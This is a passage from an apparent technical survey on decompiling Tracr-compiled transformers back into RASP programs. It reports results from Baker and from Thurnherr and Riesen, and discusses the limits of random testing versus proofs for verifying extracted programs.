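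Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, generated hundreds of thousands of random RASP programs of up to 15 lines and compiled them. He then trained GPT-style models to predict each program from the weights, and repeated the experiment with two less artificial kinds of network. In the compressed networks, a learned matrix squeezes the residual stream into fewer coordinates, so the variables overlap. In the third kind, all the weights start at random and learn to imitate a compiled network block by block. The table gives the percentage of program tokens that were right, and the percentage of programs with at least 90 percent or all of their tokens right:

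| Weights | Tokens | At least 90% right | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 73.0 | 13.3 | 0.4 |
| Compiled, then compressed | 66.4 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Trained to imitate | 60.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A decompiler could get some tokens right just by knowing what typical programs look like, which makes 60 percent less impressive. The decline down the table also has more than one cause, since Baker had 900,000 examples of compiled networks but only 71,000 of trained ones, because each trained example took about ten minutes to make.

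The most common errors involved elementwise operations. When a program has two such operations at the same depth, Tracr puts both into one MLP layer, and the decompiler often reported only one. Even in a compiled network, a component may combine several steps of the program.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, did much better on compiled weights. They trained a decompiler on about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. It generates a program one token at a time, basing each token on those before it. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26 percent exactly, and 73 percent of its programs computed the same function as the original.

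The second figure is fairer, because different RASP programs can compile to the same weights, and no decompiler could then tell which of them was the original. But this figure may partly reflect how common some functions are. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60 percent computed the same function as at least one other program, although only 5 percent had identical code.

#### Why compiled weights are easier

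Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream and leaves most weights at zero, so the program's structure is almost visible in the matrices. Its attention heads also either attend to a position or ignore it. Ordinary training produces dense matrices in which many variables share the same coordinates. Baker's imitation networks are closer to ordinarily trained ones, but they still had to reproduce the compiled network's intermediate results, so training could not produce a different solution.

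Thurnherr and Riesen list the difference between compiled and trained weights as a main obstacle to using their decompiler in practice. Another is its size, since it has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

Newer work tries to make the test cases more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs with Tracr, then converts them into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained models. It also describes two existing collections, one of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and one of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. These are too small to train a decompiler, but large enough to test one or to check how often a library search finds the right function. A method that passes such tests could still fail on ordinary models, because the converted networks are built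 to follow a short program and an ordinary model may not follow one.

### Inputs that nobody tested

One decompiled program in Thurnherr and Riesen's examples differs from the original in one line. The original uses the absolute value of x, and the decompiled version uses x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The two functions give different results for every negative number, but x is a count and can't be negative, so the programs are equivalent. If a change elsewhere in the program allowed x to be negative, they would no longer be equivalent.

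If a component and its candidate function agree on 10,000 random inputs, the true failure rate is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, since (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This bound applies only to inputs from the same source. A random string of 150 bits is all ones about once in 10⁴⁵ draws, so random testing would almost certainly never check that case.

Huang and colleagues test programs on strings three times as long as those in training, partly because, they argue, a program fitted only to short strings would not help explain why a model fails on long ones. Researchers can also deliberately choose inputs such as the longest strings, strings of a single repeated symbol and near-ties. Inputs on which the leading candidates disagree are especially useful, because each one rules out at least one candidate.

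#### What a proof can add

A proof can cover every input, and a short program is much easier to reason about than a matrix of weights. In the three-line program that finds the most frequent character, the logit for each character c is proportional to n_c / n, where n_c is the number of times c occurs and n is the number of tokens so far. The most frequent character therefore has the highest logit for a string of any length, unless there is a tie.

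The proof shows that the program Huang and colleagues extracted is correct, but it doesn't show that the network is. The one-layer model the program came from gets wrong 1.6 percent of strings between 101 and 150 tokens long. The program and the network must disagree on those strings, so the proof doesn't apply to the network. A proof about any program accepted at 90 percent match accuracy has the same limitation. When Michaud and colleagues used a proof checker on their extracted program for binary addition, the result applied only to the program.

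To extend a proof about the matched function to the network, researchers would also have to show that the two agree on every input. This is sometimes easy for single components. An MLP that reads only the current token has one possible input per vocabulary item, so researchers can test every one. The MLP in the model for brackets nested up to four deep is nearly as easy to check. Its input contains only the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, so strings with the same counts give it the same input. Properly nested strings of up to 150 brackets produce fewer than 400 combinations of counts.

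Researchers could check Huang and colleagues' rules for this MLP on all of these combinations in seconds. That would show what the MLP does in the pruned program for all valid strings up to that length. It would be much harder to show that the connections removed by pruning never change a prediction in the original network, because that would require bounds on their combined effect for every string.
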